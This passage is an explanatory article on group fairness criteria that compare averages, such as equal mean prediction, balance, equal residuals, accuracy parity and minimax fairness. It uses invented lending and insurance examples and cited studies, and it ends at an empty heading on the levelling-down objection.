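# Group fairness as equal averages: exact equality and equality within a tolerance

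## What is compared: predictors, groups and averages

Group fairness is a family of criteria for judging a prediction rule by its results for groups of people, such as women and men, rather than for individuals. Employers use such rules to screen job applicants, lenders to grant loans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many of the criteria compare the groups' averages of some quantity that the rule yields for each person. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, call these criteria "expectation-based", an expectation being an average over a whole population, and distinguish them from criteria that compare the full distribution of predictions in each group. Comparing averages misses some differences that comparing distributions would catch, but it is easier to interpret and, by their account, more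 common.

Anyone who applies such a criterion has to decide which average to compare, and how closely the groups must agree.

### Predictors, outcomes and losses

A predictor is a rule f that turns a person's recorded features, x, into a number or a yes/no decision, f(x). The outcome, y, is what actually happens. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a loan example in which x holds an applicant's demographics, income level, past payment history and loan amount, and y records whether the person defaulted. The protected attribute in this example is race, and a sensitive group is the set of people who share one value of it. Zip codes often correlate with race, so predictions can still differ by race after race is deleted from x. The criteria therefore apply to the predictions and their errors, regardless of which features f uses.

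The base rate of a group is its average true outcome. When y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, this is the share of the group for whom the answer is yes. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, point out that "yes" can stand for a good outcome, such as getting a job, or a bad one, such as losing a job. They also distinguish outcomes that somebody observed, such as whether a student later graduated with high marks, from outcomes that somebody decided, such as whether a college admitted her. A base rate computed from past judgements includes any bias in those judgements.

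A loss is a number that measures how wrong one prediction is. The usual choice for numerical predictions is the squared error, (y − f(x))². Suppose a predictor gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of repaying a loan. If she repays (y = 1), the loss is 0.04, and if she defaults (y = 0), it is 0.64. The residual, y − f(x), also shows the direction of the error. It is 0.2 if she repays and −0.8 if she defaults, and a positive residual means the prediction was too low.

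For any such quantity g, E[g | A] is the average of g among the members of group A. So E[y | A] is the base rate of A, E[f | A] is its mean prediction, and E[(y − f)² | A] is its mean squared error. The mean residual, E[y − f | A], is the base rate minus the mean prediction.

### Equal, within ε, or below ζ

A criterion on averages consists of a quantity g and a requirement on its group averages. The requirement takes one of these forms, for all groups a and b:

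- exact equality: E[g | a] = E[g | b];
- equality within a tolerance ε: the gap between E[g | a] and E[g | b], in either direction, is at most ε;
- a ceiling ζ: E[g | a] ≤ ζ.

When ε = 0, the tolerance form is the same as exact equality. No ceiling reduces to exact equality in this way, because a ceiling doesn't compare groups. A ceiling of zero on the loss would allow only predictors that never err. A ceiling makes sense mainly for the loss, since a low average prediction is not obviously good for anyone.

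Some of the combinations have standard names. Equal mean prediction means that E[f | a] is the same for every group, accuracy parity means that the average loss is the same for every group, and bounded group loss sets an upper limit on each group's average loss. One can also compare mean residuals, but that comparison has no widely accepted name.

Agarwal and colleagues write equality as two inequalities, E[f | a] − E[f] ≤ 0 and E[f] − E[f | a] ≤ 0, where E[f] is the average over everybody. They then introduce a tolerance by allowing a small positive number in place of either zero. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, apply the same method to predictors that choose among several classes, with a separate tolerance for each constraint.

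The averages may also be taken over part of a group. Equalized odds, for example, requires the approval rate among applicants who repaid to be equal across groups, and likewise the approval rate among those who defaulted. In the 2018 formulation, however, the condition that selects the part cannot depend on the prediction. This excludes calibration, which selects applicants by their predicted score and requires those with the same score, such as 0.8, to repay at the same rate in every group.

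### A selection rate is an average too

Rates and probabilities, the terms used in much of the literature on yes/no decisions, are also averages. If a yes is coded as 1 and a no as 0, the share of people who get a yes is the average of those codes.

In a small hiring table invented by Makhlouf and colleagues, the predictor's decisions for seven men are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which average to a selection rate of 4/7, or 0.57. The decisions for five women are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, which average to 2/5, or 0.40, so the gap in selection rates is 0.17. Similarly, the squared error of a 0/1 decision is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate, which is 3/7 for the men and 3/5 for the women.

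For a yes/no decision, the average determines the whole distribution, because if 40% of a group get a yes, the other 60% get a no. Groups with equal averages therefore have equal distributions, and both conditions amount to demographic parity. With numerical predictions, groups can have equal averages but different distributions. Each decision in the hiring table comes from a score, with a yes for anyone at 0.5 or above. The scores average 0.44 for the men and 0.32 for the women, a gap of 0.12, while the gap in the rate of yes decisions is 0.17.

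Demographic parity for numerical predictions means that the whole distribution of predictions is the same in every group. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) express this as the requirement that, for every cut-off z, the share of people with a prediction of at least z is the same in each group. Each share is a selection rate, and so an average. Demographic parity therefore requires an equation for each pair of groups at every possible cut-off, while equal mean prediction requires only one equation per pair.

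### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender predicts the probability that an applicant will repay. Group A makes up 60% of applicants and group B the other 40%. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the lender knows whether every applicant would repay. Real lenders never learn this about the applicants they turn away.

| Average within the group | Group A | Group B | Gap |
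|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Mean prediction | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Mean residual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The model has a lower mean squared error in each group than a constant prediction would. Predicting 0.70 for every member of A would give an error of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and predicting 0.55 for every member of B would give about 0.25.

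Whether the model counts as fair to groups A and B depends on which average is compared and on the form of the requirement. The model satisfies exact equality of mean residuals, because its predictions are right on average in both groups. Its mean predictions fail exact equality and every tolerance below 0.15. Its loss fails exact accuracy parity but passes with a tolerance of 0.05. The loss also meets a ceiling of 0.20 in both groups, but group B's loss exceeds a ceiling of 0.18.

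The loss gap and the prediction gap in the last column can't be compared directly, because the 0.15 gap in mean prediction is a difference in probability, while the 0.04 gap in loss is in squared units. The size of the loss gap also depends on convention. In their example of predicting college grades, Agarwal and colleagues use half the squared error, which would turn 0.04 into 0.02 without changing any prediction. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only if we know the quantity it applies to and the scale.

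The result also depends on what each group is compared with. The lender's mean prediction over all applicants is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.64. Group A's mean is 0.06 above that, and group B's is 0.09 below it. With a tolerance of 0.10, the model passes if each group is compared with the overall average, as in the 2018 formulation, but fails if the groups are compared with each other, because their means differ by 0.15.

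### From test bias to fair regression

Comparing group averages is older than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, employment and admission tests came under scrutiny, and psychologists looked for ways to measure their bias. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the first quantitative measure to T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company. She defined a test as biased against or in favour of a subgroup if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup", which is close to a nonzero mean residual. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three schools and found little evidence of such bias, though larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted the grades of black students.

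In 1971 Richard Darlington restated the competing fairness criteria as correlations. One of them, which he called "starkly simple", was zero correlation between the test score and the group. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify it as demographic parity, which slightly overstates what it requires. With two groups, the covariance of score and group membership is the product of the two group shares and the gap in mean score (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.036 for the lender), so zero correlation makes the means equal but does not constrain the rest of the distribution. Interest in such definitions largely died out after 1976, with no agreement on which one was right.

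Machine learning researchers took up the subject again around 2009, at first for yes/no classification. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to fit linear regressions under constraints on the mean prediction or the mean residual, and crime prediction was one of their test cases. Classification still drew most of the attention. In *A General Framework for Fair Regression*, Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues (2018) first considered demographic parity within a bias ε as a criterion for numerical predictions. They judged this requirement on whole distributions too strong and required only that the means be exactly equal.

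*Fair Regression* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) considers two fairness constraints. Bounded group loss caps each group's loss at ζ. Demographic parity, with a tolerance ε, requires that at every cut-off z, the share of a group with predictions of at least z differ from the overall share by no more than ε. Agarwal and colleagues added the tolerance because exact parity gave users no way to trade accuracy against fairness, whereas bounded group loss already did through ζ. Their ε therefore limits differences between distributions, not between means. More recently, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) also limits differences between distributions, capping the distance between the prediction distributions of every two groups at ε, with ε = 0 as the strict case.

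### One name, several formulas

Names in this field are unreliable, so a reader of a paper or contract has to look for the formula. Equal selection rates are called demographic parity, statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking. Some authors call them "group fairness", which is also the name of the whole family. Fitzsimons and colleagues call equal mean prediction "group fairness in expectation", Li and colleagues call it "equal mean", and others call it weak demographic parity.

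Authors also disagree on whether a tolerance belongs in the definition. The 2018 reductions paper defines demographic parity as exact equality and adds slack afterwards. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) includes the tolerance in its definition of statistical parity, as a difference of at most ε. Li and colleagues have a category named "expectation equivalence within a tolerance", but its formula sets a ceiling on each group's average, and their example is bounded group loss. Under a ceiling of 0.20, one group could have an average loss of 0.01 and another 0.19, so the averages need not be close to equal.

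Accuracy parity is the most confusing case because the term is used for both exact equality and equality within a tolerance. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) defines it as exact equality of mean squared errors and calls the distance from equality the "error gap". *Fairness Metrics Ontology* (McGuinness, Powers and colleagues, 2022), a structured catalogue of fairness terms, calls the exact version "equal accuracy for regression" and reserves "accuracy parity" for a gap in expected loss that stays below a bound.

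That bound is a simplified version of an inequality that Chi and colleagues proved for every predictor whose predictions and outcomes stay within a fixed range. Nobody chooses it as a tolerance, and because the inequality holds for all such predictors, it cannot be used to distinguish fair ones from unfair ones. For the lender, the first term of the original inequality is eight times the difference in base rates, or 1.2, and the other term is never negative. Squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so no model the lender could build would exceed the bound.

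## Choosing a criterion on predictions

The lender's predictions average 0.70 in group A and 0.55 in group B. Whether that gap of 0.15 counts against the model depends on what the predictions ought to reflect, and people who disagree about this end up with different criteria. Written for all groups a and b, with P for the share of a group, the main ones are:

- equal mean prediction: E[f | a] = E[f | b];
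- demographic parity: P(f ≥ z | a) = P(f ≥ z | b) at every cut-off z;
- balance: E[f | a, y = 1] = E[f | b, y = 1], and the same with y = 0;
- equal mean residual: E[y − f | a] = E[y − f | b].

Equal mean prediction and demographic parity don't use the true outcome y, so a lender can check them without knowing who repaid. Balance and equal mean residual require outcome data, so any problems with those data affect the results.

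### Equal averages whatever the outcome

Equal mean prediction prevents a difference in base rates from producing a difference in average predictions. If the lender keeps its overall average at 0.64, it has to lower A's predictions by 0.06 on average and raise B's by 0.09. The criterion doesn't limit how much predictions vary within each group or require them to be accurate. A lender that scored A's applicants carefully and gave everyone in B a score of 0.64 would pass. Demographic parity rules out giving everyone in B the same score, but it would still allow a lender to assign B's applicants scores drawn at random from A's.

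Both criteria also rule out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, Charpentier (2022) considers two groups in which 25% and 75% of people have the outcome. A model that made no mistakes would select 25% of one group and 75% of the other, so Charpentier writes that requiring equal rates means "choosing the wrong model".

The usual defence of equal averages is that the recorded outcomes may be unfair. Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, find it counterintuitive to force equal premiums on age groups with different risks, but they think parity becomes crucial when past unfair decisions have shaped the outcome data. Suppose B's applicants defaulted more often because earlier lenders charged them higher interest. A model that predicts those defaults correctly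 will carry the effect of the higher interest into its predictions. This argument justifies removing the part of the gap between the groups' averages that past treatment caused. It justifies equal averages only if past treatment caused the whole gap, and lending records alone can't show whether it did.

People also disagree about the remedy, because equalising the averages usually means treating the groups differently. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) contrasts the views of two US Supreme Court justices on this point. Harry Blackmun wrote in 1978 that "in order to get beyond racism, we must first take account of race", whereas John Roberts wrote in 2007 that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race.

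### Why equal means are weaker than equal distributions

Researchers often use equal mean prediction as a stand-in for demographic parity. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues explain in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) that constraints on yes/no decisions are hard to impose in training, so people constrain the average score instead. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz call equal means "weak" demographic parity and equal distributions "strong" demographic parity. The strong condition implies the weak one, but groups with equal means can still have very different distributions.

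Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while in a second group half score 0.2 and half score 0.8. Both means are 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. A cut-off of 0.4 selects everybody from the first group and half of the second. So even when the means are equal, which group is selected less often depends on the cut-off, which somebody else may choose later.

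A single outlier can have the same effect. In a toy example from *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), one group has four people who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, and the other has six people who all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5. Han and colleagues also found the problem in a neural network they trained on US census data on employment, with a penalty on the gap in mean score between men and women. The means were almost equal, but the distributions still differed.

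Equal selection rates at one cut-off do not guarantee equal rates at another. If one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and another has scores of 0.45 and 0.65, a cut-off of 0.5 selects half of each group, but a cut-off of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. Han and colleagues conclude that measures comparing whole distributions should replace both the mean gap and the gap at a single cut-off. This is right for measuring demographic parity, but the mean gap can be the right quantity for someone who never applies a cut-off, and much of the insurance debate concerns such a case.

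The implication in the other direction does hold. Take scores between 0 and 1. A person who scores 0.7 passes every cut-off up to 0.7, which is 70% of all possible cut-offs. If we average a group's selection rate over all cut-offs, we therefore get its mean score:

E[f | a] = ∫₀¹ P(f ≥ z | a) dz.

Subtracting the same equation for group b gives

|E[f | a] − E[f | b]| ≤ ∫₀¹ |P(f ≥ z | a) − P(f ≥ z | b)| dz ≤ the largest gap in selection rates at any cut-off.

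The middle term is the average gap in selection rates over all cut-offs. Han and colleagues prove the first inequality. Jiang and colleagues prove that the middle term equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average amount by which scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For the uniform and split groups, the three terms are 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean gap is zero because the uniform group's higher selection rate at cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.5 cancels its lower rate between 0.5 and 0.8.

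So a tolerance on distributions also limits the difference in means. If two groups' selection rates differ by at most 0.05 at every cut-off, their mean scores differ by at most 0.05. *Fair Regression*, by Agarwal and colleagues, compares each group with the whole population, so its constraint keeps each group's mean within ε of the overall mean. The lender's means differ by 0.15, so its selection rates must differ by at least 0.15 at some cut-off.

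The largest gap in shares controls the gap in means when predictions lie between 0 and 1, but not when they have no upper limit. The Wasserstein-1 distance controls it in both cases. Suppose everyone in two groups of policyholders pays a premium of 500, and 1% of one group then moves up to 50,500. The share of that group above any cut-off changes by at most 0.01, but its mean rises by 500.

### Equal averages among people with the same outcome

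Someone who accepts that base rates differ may still object if people with the same outcome get different scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) expresses this as two conditions. Balance for the positive class means that people with y = 1 have the same average score in every group, and balance for the negative class means the same for people with y = 0. One of the paper's cases is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Critics complained that white defendants who went on to commit crimes had received lower scores than black defendants who did so. In the negative class, the complaint would come from people who never reoffended but received higher scores than such people in another group, and who "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores", as the paper puts it.

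For yes/no decisions, the average among people with y = 1 is the share of them who get a yes. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires this share to be equal across groups. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people with y = 0. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives the argument for both, which is that they allow a predictor that always matches the true outcome, even when base rates are unequal. Equal opportunity on its own suits cases where the main worry is a wrongful no, such as refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it.

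The lender's table of averages is enough to check balance if we add one assumption: that the scores are calibrated in each group, so that of the people scored 0.8, 80% repay. The average of y × f is then the same as the average of f², and the mean squared error reduces to the base rate minus the average of f². That average is 0.70 − 0.16 = 0.54 in group A and 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 in group B. Dividing by the base rates gives the mean score of the applicants who will repay, 0.771 in A and 0.636 in B. Applicants who will default average 0.533 in A and 0.444 in B. A good borrower from B therefore scores 0.135 lower, on average, than a good borrower from A, although every score means what it appears to mean. (Calibration and both balance conditions can hold together only in special cases, as Kleinberg and colleagues prove.)

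The gap arises because y depends partly on chance. Suppose an insurer knows each driver's true chance of a claim and charges exactly for it. In a mixed group, half the drivers have a 5% risk and half have 15%, while in an even group everyone has 10%. Three quarters of the mixed group's claims come from the riskier half, so the drivers who claim are charged, on average, for a 12.5% risk. In the even group, they are charged for a 10% risk. Balance fails even though the groups have equal base rates and every price matches the driver's true risk. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for equalized odds in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. They construct a model in which the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction of claims, but the obvious price still violates the criterion.

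This objection is strongest for rare events such as accidents, where a year without a claim is weak evidence of how risky a driver is. It weakens as outcomes become more predictable. Bias in the records is a separate problem, and Moriah and colleagues consider equalized odds feasible only when historical bias has not affected y. Balance also still compares averages, so good borrowers in two groups could have the uniform and split scores described above, and a cut-off of 0.6 would again select none of one group and half of the other.

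### Equal average errors

Equal mean residual forbids predictions that are too low, on average, for one group compared with another. The perfect predictor satisfies it, and a difference in base rates carries over to the mean predictions. *Error Parity Fairness* (2022) places it under the principle of equal opportunity, and equal mean prediction under the principle of equal outcome. Cleary's standard for an unbiased test was stricter, since it would reject a test that overpredicts everyone's grades by half a point, which equal mean residual allows.

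The two criteria on means are linked by simple arithmetic:

gap in mean residual = gap in base rates − gap in mean prediction.

For the lender, the gap in mean residuals is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. If the lender made the mean predictions equal, this gap would become 0.15, with outcomes overpredicted for B's applicants and underpredicted for A's.

Like equal mean prediction, the criterion is easy to satisfy with a poor model. If 70% of borrowers in A and 55% in B repay, a lender could give everyone in A a score of 0.70 and everyone in B a score of 0.55, and both mean residuals would be zero. Reliable borrowers in B would then score too low because of the unreliable ones, and the group average would not show it. The criterion also does not help someone who considers the base rates themselves unjust.

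### What equal average premiums mean

In insurance, y is a policyholder's claims and f is the premium, so equal mean prediction means that the average premium is the same in every group. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, define demographic parity by this equation and add that it implies the premium is statistically independent of the group.

Equal average premiums do not guarantee independence, which means that knowing someone's premium gives us no information about their group, and vice versa. If every woman pays 500, while half the men pay 200 and half pay 800, the averages are equal, yet we can infer every customer's sex from their premium. Independence implies equal means, as Charpentier notes, but the converse holds only when the prediction can take just two values. Confusing the two criteria matters in practice because Boonen and colleagues measure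 parity by the ratio of the two groups' average premiums, which would be 1 in this example.

The real example, Irish private health insurance, also satisfies the stronger condition. Under a system called community rating, everyone on a given plan pays the same premium whatever their health, so the distribution of premiums on that plan is the same in every group.

Car insurers usually start from unequal averages. In the motor insurance data of Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, the chance of a claim within a year is 8.67% overall, 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. To equalise average premiums, they consider multiplying every woman's premium by 8.67/8.20, a rise of almost 6%, and every man's by 8.67/8.94, a cut of 3%. If each claim costs 1,000, the average premium rises from 82.00 to 86.70 for women and falls from 89.40 to 86.70 for men, while the insurer's total income stays the same. They call this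 rescaling "perhaps a bit too simplistic" because it ignores differences in shape between the two groups' distributions, and propose moving both groups to a common distribution instead.

### Who subsidises whom

After the rescaling, the average woman pays 4.70 more than her expected claims and the average man 2.70 less. Boonen and colleagues object that this kind of transfer makes people at lower risk subsidise people at higher risk, which violates the principle that each person should pay for their own risk. The transfer may also drive low-risk customers away. If they leave for a cheaper competitor or drop their cover, the average claim among those who stay rises, premiums rise too, and more people leave. Insurers call this adverse selection or anti-selection.

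The description of who pays is accurate only for groups. A woman with a bad driving record also pays almost 6% more after the rescaling, and a very safe man pays 3% less, so between these two people the higher-risk driver subsidizes the lower-risk one. Someone who wants individuals to pay for their own risk can therefore object that the transfer depends on sex, and on risk only as far as sex predicts it, which is a stronger objection than the usual one.

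One reply is that insurance always involves such transfers. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, point out that insurers generally sort policyholders into tariff classes and average the risk prices within each class, so some members pay more than their own risk price and others less. This pooling can by itself leave protected groups with different average effects. Since every tariff with classes involves some subsidy, a subsidy is not a decisive objection to a tariff. But a subsidy between women and men still needs an argument in its favor, for example that people should not pay for a trait they did not choose.

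There is some evidence from Europe on whether customers would leave. Insurers in the European Union have had to charge unisex prices since the end of 2012. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, this did not significantly change consumer behaviour or cause anti-selection, which it attributes to both sexes needing cover. This evidence is limited because a ban on using sex as a rating factor does not require equal average premiums, since men can still pay more through the cars they choose. The difference in risk between the sexes is also modest, at least in cases like the motor data above, so the result is little guide to what would happen if health cover were priced the same for the young and the old.

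A compromise is to require equal averages only among people with the same legitimate risk factors. If r stands for those factors, this condition, called conditional demographic parity, is E[f | r, a] = E[f | r, b] for every value of r. Boonen and colleagues observe that it reduces to their ordinary parity criterion when r is empty, and to ignoring the protected attribute when r contains every other variable. People can still disagree about which factors belong in r. A postcode, for example, may reflect both real differences in accident risk and the racial make-up of a neighbourhood.

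The compromise is close to what some US regulators test. Huang and Hooker's *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) finds versions of it in the tests that Colorado and New York specify, and applies it to quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Premiums were between $34 and $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk, and every insurer failed. The data describe zip codes rather than people, and the protected attribute is inferred, so Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of their method, not a verdict on any company. Even so, an argument about subsidies between risk levels is a weak defence of a gap that remains after allowing for risk.

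### The same tariff at different insurers

A practical objection to demographic parity is that it makes the prices a company can charge depend on who its customers are. In an example by Lindholm and colleagues, expected claims depend on a single factor, X₁, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute among one company's customers and no correlation among another's. The second company can price on X₁ and satisfy demographic parity, but the first cannot, even though X₁ predicts claims equally well for both and European guidelines expressly allow its use. Lindholm and colleagues conclude that the first company would have to charge everyone the same price, and that such a rule would distort the market.

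The conclusion about a flat price is too strong. The model includes another permitted factor, X₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute and no effect on expected claims. The combination 0.9·X₁ − 0.1·X₂ has zero correlation with the protected attribute, and because X₁, X₂ and the attribute are jointly normal in the example, the combination is also independent of the attribute. Its correlation with X₁ is about 0.99, so the first company could satisfy demographic parity with prices very close to its original ones. Part of the objection still holds, because two companies facing the same risks would have to use different formulas, and the first would be adjusting premiums for a factor that has no effect on expected claims.

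Regulators could deal with the difference between companies by judging every tariff on a common population. Hansen and colleagues' framework allows this. The insurer's finances depend on its current portfolio, but the fairness criteria may use a reference population, such as the people to whom the insurer will offer the tariff. A given tariff would then get the same result at every company. But premiums with equal averages in the reference population can have unequal averages among a company's actual customers, and surcharges and rebates that cancel out in one population may leave a surplus or a deficit in the other.

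Equal mean prediction is less demanding here than demographic parity, because an insurer has to correct only one number per group. But the correction depends on the population, and rescaling by group requires the insurer to use an attribute that the law may forbid it to use.

### Matching the criterion to the use

France's financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), says in a discussion paper that the choice of metric cannot be entirely standardised and should depend on the context of use, the data and the objectives. A good place to start is with what happens to the prediction after the model produces it.

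When people pay the predicted amount directly, as with a premium, the group's mean prediction multiplied by its size is the total it pays. Equal mean prediction fits if no group should pay more on average, whatever the reason. If no group should pay more than its risk justifies, equal mean residual fits better, or conditional parity if the comparison should hold at each level of risk as well as overall. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) reports experiments in which methods aimed at ordinary parity did not necessarily achieve conditional parity, so a company that needs conditional parity should target it directly. The criterion should also apply to the final price, because research cited by Huang and Hooker shows that price optimisation and customers' reactions can undo the fairness of the underlying cost model.

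Equal means are not enough for a score that other people will cut at a threshold, as the uniform and split groups show. If the cut-off is known and fixed, comparing selection rates at that point is enough. But cut-offs often vary. Han and colleagues mention colleges whose number of places changes from year to year, and doctors who adjust the threshold for a diagnosis to a patient's family history. In such cases, whoever supplies the score should compare the distributions over the whole range of plausible cut-offs. Where the outcome data are trustworthy and the main concern is deserving people who are turned away, the comparison should cover only people with y = 1, again at every plausible cut-off, because groups with equal mean scores among these people can still have different selection rates.

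For a budget forecast, the mean residual is the criterion to use, preferably with a requirement that it be near zero in each group and not just equal across groups. Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants, 6,000 from A and 4,000 from B, and wants to know how many would repay. Its model predicts 4,200 from A and 2,200 from B, and both numbers are correct. If its mean prediction were set to 0.64 in both groups, it would predict 3,840 and 2,560. The total would still be 6,400, but the forecast would be 360 too low for A and 360 too high for B. If separate branches served the two groups and received funds according to the forecast, one would run short. A similar problem occurs in health insurance, where a formula compensates insurers for their members' expected costs. When the formula predicts too little for some group, insurers are underpaid for covering it. Hansen and colleagues trace this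 example to work by Zink and Rose (2020).

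## Choosing a criterion on errors

A mean residual of zero is enough for a budget forecast, but positive and negative errors can cancel out over a group. Squaring the errors before averaging prevents this. If L(a) is the average squared error of group a, accuracy parity requires that L(a) = L(b) for all groups a and b, or that |L(a) − L(b)| ≤ ε if a tolerance is allowed. Bounded group loss requires that L(a) ≤ ζ for every group. Minimax fairness requires the largest L(a) to be as small as any available predictor can make it.

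Agarwal and colleagues mention speech and face recognition as uses for a ceiling on each group's error, because the aim there is to serve every group well. They allow the ceiling to differ between groups.

The lender's model has losses of 0.16 in group A and 0.20 in group B, so it passes a tolerance of 0.05 but fails exact parity and a ceiling of 0.18. Checking minimax fairness also requires knowing what losses other predictors could achieve.

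### Equal losses for the lender

The quickest way to exact parity is to make group A's predictions worse. Adding 0.2 to all of them is enough. Group A's mean residual is zero, so adding a constant c raises its mean squared error by exactly c², from 0.16 to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Group B's loss stays at 0.20. The gap is now zero, and neither group has better predictions than before. This is levelling down: closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. (Some scores would end up above 1. The lender could avoid that by replacing the scores of a random 80% of A's applicants with 0.70, which also gives a loss of 0.20.)

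Subtracting 0.2 from A's predictions would give the same losses as adding 0.2, but with higher scores some applicants would get loans they can't repay, and with lower scores others would be denied loans they could repay. Accuracy parity doesn't distinguish between the two changes because squared error doesn't depend on whether a prediction is too high or too low.

The lender could instead retrain the model with more weight on group B. Suppose that no available predictor brings B's loss below 0.19, and that the best of those that reach 0.19 has a loss of 0.17 in group A. The options are then:

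| Predictor | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Overall loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.176 | 0.04 |
| Current model, A made worse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Retrained for B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.178 | 0.02 |
| Retrained for B, A made worse | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.190 | 0 |

### The lowest ceiling that can be met

A predictor meets a ceiling ζ exactly when its largest group loss is at most ζ. The lowest ceiling that any predictor can meet is therefore the minimax value, the smallest achievable value of the largest group loss. In the lender's case this is 0.19, so no available predictor can meet a ceiling of 0.18.

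Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, use this link to explore the choice of ceiling. They first find the minimax value, then look for the predictor with the lowest overall loss under each of a series of higher ceilings. The highest ceiling they use is the largest group loss of the unconstrained model (0.20 for the lender), because raising it further changes nothing. They note that a small increase in the ceiling can sometimes greatly reduce overall loss.

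They also show that a minimax predictor is at least as good for every group as any predictor with equal losses. If a predictor's loss is e in every group, then its largest group loss is e. The minimax predictor minimizes the largest group loss, so its loss is at most e in every group.

The argument compares only predictors from the same set of available models, and it doesn't show that a minimax predictor is better for everyone than the model already in use. Retraining for B, for example, raises A's loss from 0.16 to 0.17. The last predictor in the table, with a loss of 0.19 in both groups, is a minimax predictor too, since its largest loss is also 0.19. The lender needs a further rule to exclude it, such as choosing the minimax predictor with the lowest overall loss.

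Accuracy parity doesn't always involve levelling down either. If the lender gradually shifts accuracy from A to B and their losses meet, the predictor at that point is both minimax and equal, and the increase in A's loss has reduced B's. If B's loss reaches its minimum while A's is still lower, only levelling down can close the rest of the gap. The objection to exact parity therefore depends on how low the worse-served group's loss can go, which is an empirical question.

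Training a separate model for each group also gives a minimax solution, because each group gets its own lowest loss. But the groups can't overlap, so a lender that wants to protect both women and black applicants has to split applicants by combinations of sex and race. This approach also uses the protected attribute to make predictions, which the law may forbid in credit and insurance.

### Minimax and equal error on real data

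Diana and colleagues compared their minimax algorithm with the equal-error version of the 2018 reductions method. Their clearest example uses 8,760 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups and linear regression as the model. The two solutions differed only in winter and autumn, where the equal-error model raised the error to the minimax value without lowering it in spring or summer. The arithmetic would be the same for groups of people.

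The comparison on COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending, covered 4,904 defendants grouped by race and by sex. Group errors ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325 under the minimax model. Every group had a higher error under the equal-error model, between 0.38 and 0.39.

Equality alone can't explain a result that bad. The paper notes that errors can be equalized by starting from the minimax solution and adding mistakes for the groups with lower errors, which would put every group at about 0.325. The further rise to 0.38 must come from the limits of the linear models or from the training method, which is only a heuristic for yes/no decisions. The errors were also measured on the training data, so they don't show how the models would treat new defendants.

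A third dataset describes violent crime in 1,594 US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. At first, mostly white communities had the lowest mean squared error, 0.005, and mostly black communities had the highest. The minimax algorithm reduced the largest group error to slightly under 0.02. Three groups ended with nearly the same error, and the error for white communities was only slightly lower. Minimax fairness rules out losses in accuracy that help no one, but it can still make predictions much less accurate for one group in order to improve them for the worst-served group, as it did here for white communities.

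A ceiling can also apply to one kind of mistake, such as predicting that people will reoffend when they do not. In the COMPAS data, the model with the lowest overall error made this mistake for 37% of the people who did not reoffend in the worst-affected group. Minimax fairness does not help with this rate, because a model that never predicts reoffending has a rate of zero in every group. That model's overall error was 44%, compared with 39% for a model with a 5% ceiling on the rate. An authority that considers wrongful detention worse than wrongful release could use such figures to choose a ceiling.

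### The levelling-down objection

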